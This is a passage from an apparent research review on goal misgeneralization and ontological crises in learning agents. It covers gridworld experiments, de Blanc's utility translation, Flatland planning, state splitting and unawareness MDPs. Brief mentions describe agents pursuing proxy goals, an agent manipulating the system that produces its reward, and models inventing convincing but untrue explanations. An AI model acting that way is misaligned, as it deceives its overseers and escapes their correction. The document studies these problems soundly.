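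The agent's representation did not change in the test. Its input showed the contents of every square and the number of shields the agent held, so it included the fact that no monsters were left. Reward did not continue either, because the test was zero-shot.

Shah and colleagues also studied a case in which reward did continue. In their Tree Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down and keeps learning throughout, with no separate test and no resets. The grid holds up to ten trees. When $n$ are left, the probability that a new one appears is

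$$r=\max\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right),$$

which is about 29% for nine trees, 9% for one tree, and one in a million for none. A beginner chops so rarely that getting faster always pays, so its experience up to that point fits both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible".

As the agent improved, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when only a few remained. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum probability of regrowth to zero, and the agent wiped out the trees and never recovered. Continued reward could correct the agent's goal only while the agent could still earn some.

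### Preference, habit or bad forecast

Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not the network represents that goal or has any "desire" for it. The 25-step agents could therefore meet this definition without having come to value shields. They may simply have a habit of moving towards the nearest shield, or they may misjudge the future and collect shields because they expect more monsters, just as the other agent may collect keys because it expects more chests.

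How to correct the agent depends on why it collects shields. If it wrongly predicts that the monsters will come back, it needs to learn that they won't. If it collects shields out of habit or a real preference, that knowledge won't help, and it needs to learn to leave shields alone.

In Keys and Chests, the agent chases keys it already holds, which appear in its inventory display. This suggests a habit of moving towards anything that looks like a key, since an agent that valued having keys would have no reason to chase them. The agent may also be mistaking the inventory display for part of the maze.

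Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two scripted agents that work as efficiently as possible, one at collecting keys and the other at opening chests. This would show which goal better fits the trained agent's behaviour. It wouldn't rule out that the agent is following a habit, because an agent that always goes to the nearest key would often behave much like the key-collecting script.

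The layout of the shields could be used to test whether an agent has a preference for shields or only a simple habit of heading for the nearest one. The grid would have no monsters or apples, with one shield three steps to the agent's left and others four, five and six steps to its right. An agent that goes left first reaches the shields at steps 3, 10, 11 and 12. If it goes right first, it reaches them at steps 4, 5, 6 and 15, which is sooner on average. An agent that wants shields as soon as possible should therefore go right, while one that always heads for the nearest shield will go left. A more sophisticated habit, such as heading for clusters, would also pass, but the distinction between a habit and a goal matters less as the habit passes more of these tests.

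To test whether a 25-step agent collects shields because it wrongly expects monsters to return, the experimenter could train it further on long episodes with apples but no monsters or shields. The agent could then learn that monsters don't return, without having to pass up shields. If that expectation was why it collected shields, it should collect fewer once they are put back. But the extra training might also strengthen its pursuit of apples, so a drop would be weak evidence at best for this explanation. If the agent collected as many shields as before, that would be better evidence against it.

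Neither paper reports tests like these. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's reward estimates, but only in CoinRun. The equivalent test in Monster Gridworld would check whether the critic predicts more reward when the agent holds an extra shield and there are no monsters. Even a clear result might not explain the agent's behaviour, since the actor's behaviour in CoinRun did not match the critic's estimates.

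A language model was also drawn to useless keys, although nobody had trained it with reward in the grids where it met them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to navigate gridworlds written as text. When the grid had a key but no door for it to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of 100 runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, an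 agent can be drawn to a useful kind of object without having learned its use in its current environment.

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't establish what an agent is pursuing, since it may be acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs. For the plain navigation task, they trained a small network to reconstruct a language model's apparent map of the grid from its internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the model's non-optimal moves would have been optimal if that map had been accurate. A similar analysis of a shield-collecting agent could show whether it registers that the monsters are gone, but not whether it uses that information. When Arghal and colleagues edited the language model's activations, its choices changed only if they edited every layer at once.

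## Agents moved into a larger model of the world: two finite-state studies

Most of the maze and gridworld tests left the agent's representation unchanged after training. Two other studies replace the agent's model of the world. One, from 2011, uses a formula to carry a goal from an old model into a new one. The other, from 2024, measures how much an old plan helps an agent whose world has grown. Both use models with finitely many states, and neither trains a neural network.

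### Goals that lose their meaning

An agent's goal may be defined in terms of the things in its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, an agent might have to keep a region at a certain temperature and understand temperature as the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so it is no longer obvious which states have the right temperature. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, a short entry on a discussion site, gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences around a different view of life.

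*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes ontological crises as cases where the objects we value turn out not to be part of better models. Model splintering is a later name for a closely related problem. Ontological crises differ from goal misgeneralization in when the trouble starts. The CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal before anyone moved the coin. De Blanc's agent has the goal its programmer wrote down, and the trouble starts when the states the goal refers to disappear or multiply.

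*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies a similar idea to deployed language models. Suppose that developers train a model to value transparency, which they understand as explaining its reasoning clearly. Once models can invent convincing explanations, a clear explanation is no longer necessarily true, and the original training doesn't determine whether "transparency" meant clarity or truth. The paper contrasts this with ordinary distributional shift, which developers can in principle detect and correct by retraining on new data. The contrast seems too sharp, because developers could also use new data to train a model to separate clear explanations from true ones, although someone would first have to decide which the goal requires.

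De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's inputs, including a reward signal. The set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes, so the goal stays well defined. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces it. He therefore keeps the goal as a utility function over states of the world and looks for a way to translate it into the new model.

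### Translating a utility function

De Blanc's models have a finite set of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action $x$, the model moves from its current state to a new one with probabilities given by a matrix $T^x$, and the new state produces a sensor reading with probabilities given by a matrix $A$. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ may have different numbers of states, but they must share the same actions and sensor readings.

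The translation needs a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. It can be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. A new state $s$ then gets the average utility of the old states $t$ it corresponds to:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_t \phi(t\mid s)\,U_0(t).$$

The hard part is choosing $\phi$. De Blanc wants the choice to depend on how the two models behave, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are identical apart from the labels, $\phi$ should match them up perfectly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. He therefore adds a second map from old states to new ones, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it needn't be a true inverse, and asks how well each model can simulate the other.

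To predict the effect of an action in the new model, start from a new state, use $\phi$ to translate it into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. A good pair of maps gives nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, the same measure that Brown and Young used to score their predictions, and looks for the maps that minimise

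$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(His printed formula puts both maps around the sensor matrices, which their dimensions don't allow. The last two terms above follow his description in words.)

### The corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc works through one example, in which an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

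His program started from random maps and improved them by hill climbing, a search that keeps making small changes as long as they help. The table shows the best map from ten runs, with probabilities rounded. The last column, which isn't from the paper, applies the same map to an invented goal whose utility rises evenly along the old corridor, from 0 through 1/3 and 2/3 to 1.

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility for "stand at the right end" | Utility for the evenly rising goal |
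|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, which matches de Blanc's intuition. The new middle cell has no good counterpart in the old model, and the divergence explains why the search divided it between two old cells. If the new model is certain of an outcome and the translation gives it probability $q$, the penalty is $-\ln q$, which is infinite when $q$ is zero. Suppose the middle cell corresponded only to old cell 2. Moving left from old cell 2 leads to the left end, but moving left from the new middle cell leads to new cell 2. Unless the maps also blurred the left end, the translation would give zero probability to an outcome that always happens, and the penalty would be infinite.

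Even the best maps simulate the new corridor badly in places. Moving right from new cell 2 always takes the agent to cell 3, but when the move is simulated through the old model, the probability of arriving there is only 0.283, which gives a penalty of about 1.26. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original, but this overstates the result for the middle cell, which returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

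### What the translation assumes

"The right end" and "three steps from the left end" describe the same cell in the four-cell corridor but different cells in the five-cell corridor. De Blanc mentions the second reading, which would put the agent one step short of the end, but thinks it stretches plausibility. His method puts the goal at the end because old cell 4 and new cell 5 give the same sensor reading and respond the same way to an attempt to move right. It doesn't account for why the designer wanted the agent there, so it gives the wrong answer if the agent was supposed to stand by a socket three steps from the left end.

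The evenly rising goal has the same problem. In five cells, an even rise would be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but the map instead preserves the utility of standing next to each end. The designer could have wanted either result, and a criterion based only on movements and sensor readings can't determine which.

The method assumes that the designer doesn't care about a new distinction, at least when it makes no difference to how the agent moves. In a pure refinement, such as the earlier corridor example where a lamp splits each location into two states, the obvious map sends both states to the original location, so both get its old utility.

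The method also returns an answer however poor the match is. The probabilities for each new state must add up to one, so every new state gets a weighted average of old utilities, and none can have a higher utility than the best old state or a lower one than the worst. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines utility through a specification that should match certain objects in a model the agent learns for itself. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching, which can make the problem easier to notice. For an agent whose valued objects are missing from the better model, this seems safer than averaging over poor matches, although an agent that searches indefinitely isn't much use.

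De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, says that it applies only to a certain class of models, and admits that it isn't computationally tractable for large ones. For two models of 1,000 states each, each map would have a million entries. Even in the corridor, the search found several local optima, so two agents with the same old goal and the same new model could end up with different translated goals if their searches started in different places.

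Readers at the time also raised objections in a forum thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One was that changing ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms "seems doomed or at least highly premature". Another was that de Blanc doesn't explain why he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. He specifies the order, treating each model's own predictions as the true ones, but doesn't argue that this is the right way to compare goals.

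At the end of the paper, he suggests dropping the distinction between two models. A programmer could instead specify a single large model, give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. The agents trained in CoinRun and the mazes were in a similar situation, because their rewards covered only part of the space they later met. His suggestion leaves open how the agent will generalise, which is what those experiments test.

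### Flatland

*When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, 2024) looks for a measurable sign of what philosophers call an epistemically transformative experience, one that teaches someone something they couldn't have worked out beforehand. A colour-blind person who sees red for the first time after an operation seems to have such an experience. By contrast, someone who has tasted avocados, raspberries and milkshakes can probably imagine an avocado-raspberry milkshake before trying one. The study uses an agent modelled on Edwin Abbott's *Flatland*, a story about a creature in a two-dimensional world.

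The agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid and has to name the object in it, which is one of four: a 2 × 4 rectangle, a 2 × 2 square, a 3 × 2 rectangle or a 4 × 2 rectangle. A correct guess earns 2,000 points, a wrong one loses 1,000, and either ends the episode. Each move or turn subtracts 0.10. The agent always knows its position and direction, but it sees only five yes-or-no values, each showing whether one part of its field of view contains the object. Two of the objects have the same width when seen straight on from one side, so the agent may have to walk around the object to identify it.

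This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent can't see the full state. The agent instead keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, it updates its belief $b$ to

$$b'(s')=\eta\,Z(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, $Z$ gives the probability of the observation, and $\eta$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. In Flatland, this largely means striking out objects that don't fit the view. If the agent gives its favourite object probability $p$, guessing is worth

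$$2000p-1000(1-p)=3000p-1000.$$

A guess has an expected score of −250 points when four equally likely objects remain, 500 when two remain, and 2,000 when only one remains. Another look lowers the score by a tenth of a point, so the agent should nearly always keep looking until it is certain, and then guess.

### The planner and the scrambled plan

The agent's policy comes from a planner called SARSOP. A policy for a POMDP has to cover beliefs as well as locations, and the number of possible beliefs is vast. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee note in *SARSOP* that even a robot that might be anywhere on a 10 by 10 grid has a belief with 100 dimensions. Their planner concentrates on the beliefs an agent could reach from its starting point by taking the best actions. Since these actions aren't known in advance, the planner repeatedly samples reachable beliefs, improves its value estimates using the values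 of the beliefs that follow, and discards samples that look irrelevant. It also keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of the best policy, and can stop when the two are close enough.

Ongchoco and colleagues use the planner's computing time to measure learning. They solve the 10 by 10 world, change it, and then give the planner the old policy as a starting point. If the old policy contains useful knowledge, the planner should finish sooner with it than without it.

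The comparison planner starts with the same policy, but with its links between beliefs and actions randomly permuted. This gives it as much material to revise, but the content is useless. Starting it with nothing would be unfair, because revising a policy and building one from nothing are different computations. As a check, the researchers kept part of the policy for the original world, scrambled the rest and timed the repair, with 1,000 runs for each amount. The repair took an average of 30.07 seconds with a quarter of the policy intact, 26.60 with half and 18.48 with three quarters. So repair time falls as the amount of useful knowledge increases, at least within a single world.

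### Two ways of growing the world

In one condition, the agent can rise out of the plane and look down. In the other, the plane grows to 12 by 12. Ongchoco and colleagues ran each condition 1,000 times. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | View from above | Larger floor |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Four new observations; "jump" and "look down" now have an effect | 44 more cells in each layer |
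| Grid before and after | 10 × 10 × 2, then the same | 10 × 10 × 2, then 12 × 12 × 2 |
| Seconds from the old plan | 6.70 (6.57–6.83) | 8.35 (8.14–8.56) |
| Seconds from the scrambled plan | 6.78 (6.63–6.92) | 73.05 (69.74–76.37) |

The old plan helped the agent solve the larger floor almost nine times faster but gave it no detectable advantage with the view from above. By the study's definition, only the view from above is epistemically transformative.

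The "new dimension" formally adds no states, because the state space had two layers from the start. The original agent could already choose to jump or look down, but neither action did anything. When the dimension opens, both actions begin to work, and an agent that looks down from the upper layer receives one of four new observations. In practice, the change still enlarges the state space, because the agent could not reach the upper layer before. But the number of formal states is a poor guide to which change matters more to the planner, since old knowledge helps in the condition where that number grows.

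Adding observations also puts Flatland outside the scope of de Blanc's method, which requires both models to share the same sensor readings. He lists new sensors as a problem for others to solve.

The short planning times for the view from above could also be due to how easy the new task is. The agent jumps, looks down and names what it sees, and the planner finds this in under seven seconds whatever it starts with. The old plan may contain nothing relevant, or the task may be too short for any plan to save much time. Ongchoco and colleagues also attribute the short times to the easy task, but they treat the old plan's failure to speed up planning as evidence of learning from scratch. Starting the planner with a partly correct plan for the new world would help check this. If that also took about 6.7 seconds, the measure couldn't detect useful knowledge in a task this easy. A harder version,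 in which the view from above identified only some of the objects, would also give the old plan more chance to help.

An agent can relearn slowly even when its old plan still works. With the new dimension added, the agent can still walk around the object as before, and a 20-step tour reduces the reward by only 2 points out of 2,000. If the experimenters had frozen the old plan and tested it zero-shot, it would probably still have identified the object and earned nearly full reward (leaving aside discounting). On the larger floor, the frozen plan would have had no instructions for the new cells, so the larger floor might have been the more disruptive change in a zero-shot test.

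### What changed in the plan

Ongchoco and colleagues also compared the policies directly, because computing time doesn't show what the agent relearned. They turned each policy into probabilities for the available actions, then measured the divergence between old and new probabilities at corresponding beliefs. To give more weight to the states that matter for the task, they ran each policy 500 times from random starting points and counted how often the agent visited each state.

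The weighted divergence averaged 0.024 for the view from above and 0.004 for the larger floor. Both values depend on how much randomness the conversion adds to the agent's choices, so the comparison between them is more informative than either value alone. With the view from above, behaviour changed most near the edges of the grid, where a two-dimensional agent gets its best view of the object, while on the larger floor it changed most near the centre. Unlike the times, these changes in behaviour don't depend on how quickly the planner can find a new plan, so they are better evidence that the old plan was wrong for the new dimension.

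They then asked people to imagine being a circle in Flatland and to compare the two changes by moving a slider between the three-dimensional world and the expanded one. There were apparently 50 participants, judging by the reported statistics. On average, they said that the three-dimensional world would be harder to imagine, would change their actions more and would be harder to describe to friends at home. The result was weakest for imagination ($p=0.034$, against $p<0.001$ for the other two), which is a slight problem because the study started from the idea that some experiences can't be imagined in advance.

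The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only two worlds, and a reader who knows the story could have guessed which one people would pick. Ongchoco and colleagues suggest testing a graded range of changes, with more colours, cells or dimensions. That would show whether the measure matches people's judgements when the answer is less obvious.

### Reusing a plan and keeping a goal

SARSOP receives the reward function, including the 2,000 points for a correct guess, as part of each world's description, so neither the old plan nor the scrambled one introduces a separate goal into the new world. If SARSOP runs until its bounds meet, the starting plan should affect how long it takes but not which goal the finished policy is optimized for. A proxy goal could not survive this procedure. Even if the old plan had identified the object by a feature that only happened to work in two dimensions, the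 planner would have corrected the plan wherever relying on that feature lost points.

Flatland therefore measures policy reuse, meaning how much of an old plan saves work on a new problem. Roboticists want policy reuse because it saves computation. Kurniawati and Patrikalakis note in *Point-Based Policy Transformation* that most POMDP planners recompute everything when the environment changes, and they propose adapting the old policy instead. But an agent can reuse nearly all of a plan for a different goal. If the reward in Flatland changed so that the agent had to name the wrong object, its routes for getting a good view would still be useful, and only its last action would have to change. Conversely, the agent with the view from above pursues the same goal as before but uses almost none of its old routine.

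Ongchoco and colleagues suggest that their framework may help distinguish experiences that replace a core value from those that develop one. The simulations don't yet support this, because they vary how the agent can find out which object is present, but not what it values.

De Blanc's paper has the opposite limitation. It deals directly with the goal and supplies no new reward after the model changes, but no agent learns anything in it. The programmer writes the utility function, and it is already correct when the translation begins. The paper can therefore show whether a rule for translating a goal gives sensible results, but not what a trained agent would do, since such an agent might have a proxy goal before the change and has no reason to follow de Blanc's rule afterwards. In both studies, the researchers supply the new model, so neither agent discovers the extra cell or the extra dimension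 itself.

Flatland avoids an ontological crisis because the same four objects exist before and after the change, and the view from above only makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose instead that the agent looked down and found that some of its "squares" were flat tiles and others were the bases of towers. The old reward wouldn't determine whether a tower counts as a square. An experimenter could decide this in advance, train an agent in the flat world without telling it the answer, then add the third dimension and withhold the reward. The agent's guesses about towers would show how it had extended the category, which the planning times in the actual study can't show.

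## Agents that discover missing state variables while reward continues

De Blanc and Flatland both give the agent a new model of the world. Other researchers have built agents that revise their own models during training, using reward to detect which distinctions the models lack. But reward continues after each revision, so the agent can learn from experience what the new situations are worth, whatever it was pursuing before.

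### Splitting a state when its rewards disagree

*Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) describes an agent that builds its own set of internal states. It splits a state into copies only when this helps it predict future reward, so it remembers only what the task requires.

Suppose two cells in a maze look identical to the agent, which senses only the walls next to it. Each cell has a lever. Pulling it earns 1 point 70% of the time in cell A and 30% of the time in cell B, while walking on always earns 0.6 points. The agent visits the cells equally often, always entering A from a corridor and B from a hall. If it represents both cells as a single state, it learns that pulling the lever earns 0.5 points on average, so it always walks on.

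According to the captions in McCallum's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, the agent decides whether to split a state by comparing estimates of future reward. For each action, it keeps a separate estimate for each way it can enter the state, with a confidence interval around each. If two intervals don't overlap, it splits the state.

| Pulls in each cell | Lever's value after the corridor | Lever's value after the hall | Split? |
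|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42–0.98 | 0.02–0.58 | no |
| 40 | 0.56–0.84 | 0.16–0.44 | yes |

These are approximate 95% intervals for an agent whose observed payoffs exactly match the averages. After the split, the agent pulls the lever in A and walks on in B, which raises its average reward from 0.6 to 0.65.

*When Do Differences Matter?* (Finton, 2018) gives a more general rule for when two states can share their values. The same actions should be nearly the best in both, and the states should be worth about the same. Otherwise the agent may lose reward by treating them alike, as it does here when it passes up the lever in A.

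Under either rule, the reward in training determines which distinctions the agent makes. If the cells differed only in colour and their levers gave equal reward, the agent would have no reason to separate them. An agent trained only on yellow lines would have no reason to separate colour from shape. State splitting can therefore refine a representation and still miss a distinction that matters only later.

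### What splitting can't recover

The agent could separate the two cells because it had recorded where it came from. Now suppose that it enters both from the same corridor, and that chance decides each time which cell it reaches. Write $x$ for the cell and $h$ for everything the agent has recorded. Its best estimate of the reward for action $a$ is then

$$\mathbb E[r\mid h,a]=\sum_x P(x\mid h)\,r(x,a).$$

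After any history, each cell has probability one half, so the lever is worth 0.5. However the agent divides its records and however much data it collects, its estimates will still agree, so it cannot tell a missing variable from bad luck.

However, rewards can indicate where the agent is. If it stays in the same cell for several pulls, two payoffs in a row raise the probability that it is in A to about 84%. Pulling the lever is then worth about 0.64, more than walking on.

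Even when the record contains the information, an agent may not learn to use it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests networks on automata, which are small machines with a hidden state. In 106 of 153 automata, the network could represent the hidden state, but training on reward did not teach it to do so accurately enough to pass the threshold. Failures were most common in automata whose inputs never merge two states, such as one that tracks whether a count is odd or even. The network failed on 86 of the 103 automata of this type. Some of the other 20 failures were ordinary training problems, so not every failure shows that the reward was uninformative.

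Old experience also becomes hard to reuse once the agent has averaged it into the wrong state. In *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum has the agent keep a raw log of its actions, observations and rewards. The agent chooses an action by finding earlier moments with a similar recent history and averaging their values. This took about a twentieth of the 1993 method's time in two mazes and solved two others where the earlier method had failed. When the agent draws a new distinction, it can reinterpret the log, but only if the log contains the information needed to make that distinction.

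### An agent that asks what it is missing

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, study an agent that starts out unaware of some of the problem's variables and actions. The agent can't observe these variables or perform these actions until it becomes aware of them. An expert who knows the true problem can tell the agent what it is missing.

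In Coffee-Robot, one of their test problems, a robot should buy coffee at a café and bring it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. Six yes-or-no variables describe the state: whether the owner has coffee, whether the robot has coffee, whether it is raining, whether the robot is wet, whether it has an umbrella, and which of two places it is in. The robot can move, buy coffee, deliver coffee or get an umbrella. At first, it is aware of only one variable, whether its owner has coffee, and one action, moving.

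The model is factored, meaning it treats a state as a list of variables instead of a single label. For each action, the agent learns which current variables help predict each variable's next value. For example, whether the robot will be wet after moving may depend on the rain and the umbrella but not on the coffee. The agent stores these predictions and its reward estimate as decision trees. At every step, it updates the trees and uses them to revise the estimated value of each state. It then takes the action that seems best, but with a 10% chance it acts at random instead.

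Three kinds of event can make it aware of something new.

When the agent performs badly, the expert tells it which action would have been better in the last step. To avoid constant interruptions, the expert waits at least 10 steps between pieces of advice. The expert also gives advice only if the agent's returns have fallen more than 0.1 short of the best possible or the episode has lasted more than 50 steps. If the recommended action is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its list of actions.

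**Two pieces of advice conflict.** The expert doesn't describe the state when giving advice, because this could mean listing many variables the agent doesn't know, so the agent assumes the advice applies whenever its known variables have the same values. Suppose the expert says that getting the umbrella would have been better than moving, and later, in a state that looks identical to the agent, says that moving would have been better. The expert was right both times, because it was raining only the first time. The agent concludes that it is missing a variable and asks for one that differed between the two occasions. The expert has to name only one, which may not be the one that changed the advice.

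Reward depends only on the current state and involves no chance. If two states match in every variable in the agent's reward function but gave different rewards, the function must be missing a variable. The agent then asks the expert to name one.

The last of these serves the same purpose as McCallum's test, but it needs only one contradiction because there is no noise. In the lever example, one payoff and one failure would not be enough evidence.

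### Revising the reward function

Suppose, using invented values, that a dry delivery earns 1 and a wet one earns 0.9. The robot has made only dry deliveries, so the tree representing its reward function tests only whether the user has coffee and, if so, predicts a reward of 1. After its first wet delivery, the robot has received both 1 and 0.9 when the user has coffee, and a tree with only that test can't fit both. The robot asks the expert, learns that being wet matters, and can add a second test to the tree.

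The agent then checks whether rearranging the questions would give a better tree. If a past state has no recorded value for the new variable, the agent treats it as failing any test on that variable. In this example, the robot files the old deliveries under "not wet", which is correct here but would be wrong for any that had been wet. Innes and Lascarides prove that the reward function nevertheless becomes correct in the long run, at least for every state the agent can reach with the actions it knows.

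This is literal refinement, because the agent's own representation changes to split one situation, "user has coffee", into two. But the agent gets the value of 0.9 from the reward signal, so it doesn't have to work out from an earlier goal whether a wet delivery is as good as a dry one.

### What the agent keeps

Adding a new state variable is harder than adding a new action, because the variable might affect everything the agent has already learned to predict, and the agent's records don't include the variable's past values. An agent can easily add a new action by starting a new model of its effects, since it has no earlier experience of that action.

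Innes and Lascarides considered using old data for models that leave out the new variable and only new data for models that include it. This would be unfair, because comparisons of this kind tend to favour the model scored on less data. Their agent instead discards the old counts and keeps its conclusions as a starting point. Let $Pa$ be the set of variables that the agent thinks influence some outcome. When it discovers a variable $Z$, it gives each possible set a new starting probability,

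$$P'(Pa)=\begin{cases}(1-\rho)\,P(Pa\mid D) & \text{if } Z\notin Pa,\\ \rho\,P(Pa\setminus Z\mid D) & \text{if } Z\in Pa,\end{cases}$$

where $D$ is the old data and $\rho$ is 0.1 in the experiments. Suppose that the robot was 80% confident that only rain affects whether it gets wet, and 20% confident that nothing it knew of did. It then learns about umbrellas:

| What affects getting wet | Before | After |
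|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Nothing known | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Rain and umbrella | – | 0.08 |
| Umbrella | – | 0.02 |

The agent still considers rain four times as likely as no cause and gives the umbrella a small chance of mattering. It also carries over its numerical predictions, treating them as if they came from a few earlier observations.

When the agent adds the new variable, it keeps its value estimates unchanged, which assumes that the variable doesn't affect how good a state is. De Blanc's method similarly gave both halves of a split state their old utility. The agent's rule comes from its programmers. While reward continues, the rule only gives the agent a starting point, but if reward stopped at the discovery, it would largely determine how the agent treated the new distinction.

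### Small and large tests

Innes and Lascarides tested the agent on Coffee-Robot and on Factory, where it has to shape, paint and connect two parts to make a product of the required quality.

| | Coffee-Robot | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 6 | 14 |
| Actions | 4 | 14 |
| State-action pairs | 256 | 774,144 |
| Variables known at the start | user has coffee | connected |
| Actions known at the start | move | bolt, glue, drill A, drill B |
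| Steps per run | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs averaged | 50 | 20 |

In Factory, the agent starts with a simpler version of the task in which all that matters is whether the parts are connected. It has to discover that quality also affects the reward. Bolting the parts, for example, gives a better product than gluing them.

They compared this agent with one that reset its transition model and value estimates after every discovery. Two other agents didn't learn. One followed the best policy from the start, apart from some random actions, and the other always acted at random. They also varied the expert's tolerance for mistakes.

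The main agent learned to behave optimally on both problems, and it learned faster than the agent that reset itself. With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could get an umbrella. Its final policy was slightly worse, but the umbrella added so little reward that the expert did not mention it. Tolerance made a bigger difference in Factory, where there was more to discover.

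These results match Innes and Lascarides' proof that the agent's long-run shortfall is below the expert's tolerance, however little the agent was aware of at first. The proof requires every variable to matter to some optimal choice, and their expert is always cooperative and right. The experiments lack a comparison with an agent that knows every variable and action from the start but still has to learn how they work. It is therefore unclear how much of the learning time was due to unawareness.

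### Why the final policy says little about the old goal

The agent that reset its value estimates after each discovery also learned the optimal policy in Coffee-Robot, only more slowly. It could not have carried any earlier valuation over to the new variables, so reward and advice were enough for it to learn the intended goal. The main agent's success is therefore no evidence that it extended an earlier goal.

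A stronger guarantee of convergence makes it even harder to infer an agent's earlier goal from its final policy. If every agent ends up near the best policy, agents that had the intended goal before the discovery will look the same afterwards as agents that had a proxy goal. The CoinRun test could distinguish them because it didn't let them learn from reward.

Learning speed is more informative because it depends on what the agent carried over. But the faster agent kept both its values and its model of how actions work. Like the old plans in Flatland, such a model can be useful for any goal, so the time saved may have little to do with goals.

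The expert's advice also gives the agent information about the goal, because it compares actions by how well they serve the true reward function. When the expert says "You should have taken the umbrella", the agent learns of an action and something about what the designer wants.

### Finding new actions by exploring

In *MDPs with Unawareness*, an earlier framework without an expert, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) give the agent a special "explore" action that sometimes reveals an ordinary action it didn't know it could take. They consider unknown states less of a problem because the agent can come across them by using familiar actions.

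The chance of a discovery may depend on how many actions remain hidden and how often the agent has already looked. Someone searching a new phone for its power button becomes more likely to find it as they rule out places. Someone searching for a proof may reasonably become less hopeful with each failure. If one action remains and the chance of finding it on try $t$ is $D(1,t)$, the probability of missing it $n$ times is

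$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1-D(1,t)\bigr).$$

Three invented examples show how much this chance matters:

| Chance of discovery on try $t$ | Chance of missing it $n$ times | Tries needed for a 99% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.9^n$ | 44 |
| $1/(t+1)$ | $1/(n+1)$ | 99 |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | always above 1/2 | impossible |

Halpern and colleagues show that if the chance of discovering a new action by exploring is too low, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play. If the chance is a little higher, the agent can succeed but may need exponential time. If it is high enough, polynomial time suffices. Their algorithm, URMAX, achieves near-optimal play whenever this is possible, without being told how many states or actions there are.

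Innes and Lascarides contrast their approach with later work by Rong, one of the framework's inventors, on a robot-motion problem with about 1,000 states. In their approach, an expert can reveal something relevant to the agent's current difficulty, whereas the framework's explore action reveals useful moves at random. They also report working with "around a million" states, but the 774,144 figure for Factory is the number of state-action pairs. With 14 actions, that makes 55,296 states.

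The agent learns what a new move is worth by trying it and receiving reward, not from the explore action, so this framework doesn't test an earlier goal either.

### NovGrid: the key that stops working

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a toolkit that changes the rules of a gridworld partway through training. The observation format, available actions and agent's task stay the same. The toolkit's 11 example changes include making a door need two keys instead of one, making lava harmless, and requiring the agent to repeat a command before it takes effect.

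In one demonstration, a 6 by 6 grid contains two keys and a locked door. The agent trained for 500,000 steps with one key opening the door, then for another 500,000 with the other key opening it instead. After the switch, an ordinary agent trained with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm also used in CoinRun, dropped almost to a random agent's reward of zero. It took about 300,000 steps to settle again, at a somewhat lower reward of 0.8.

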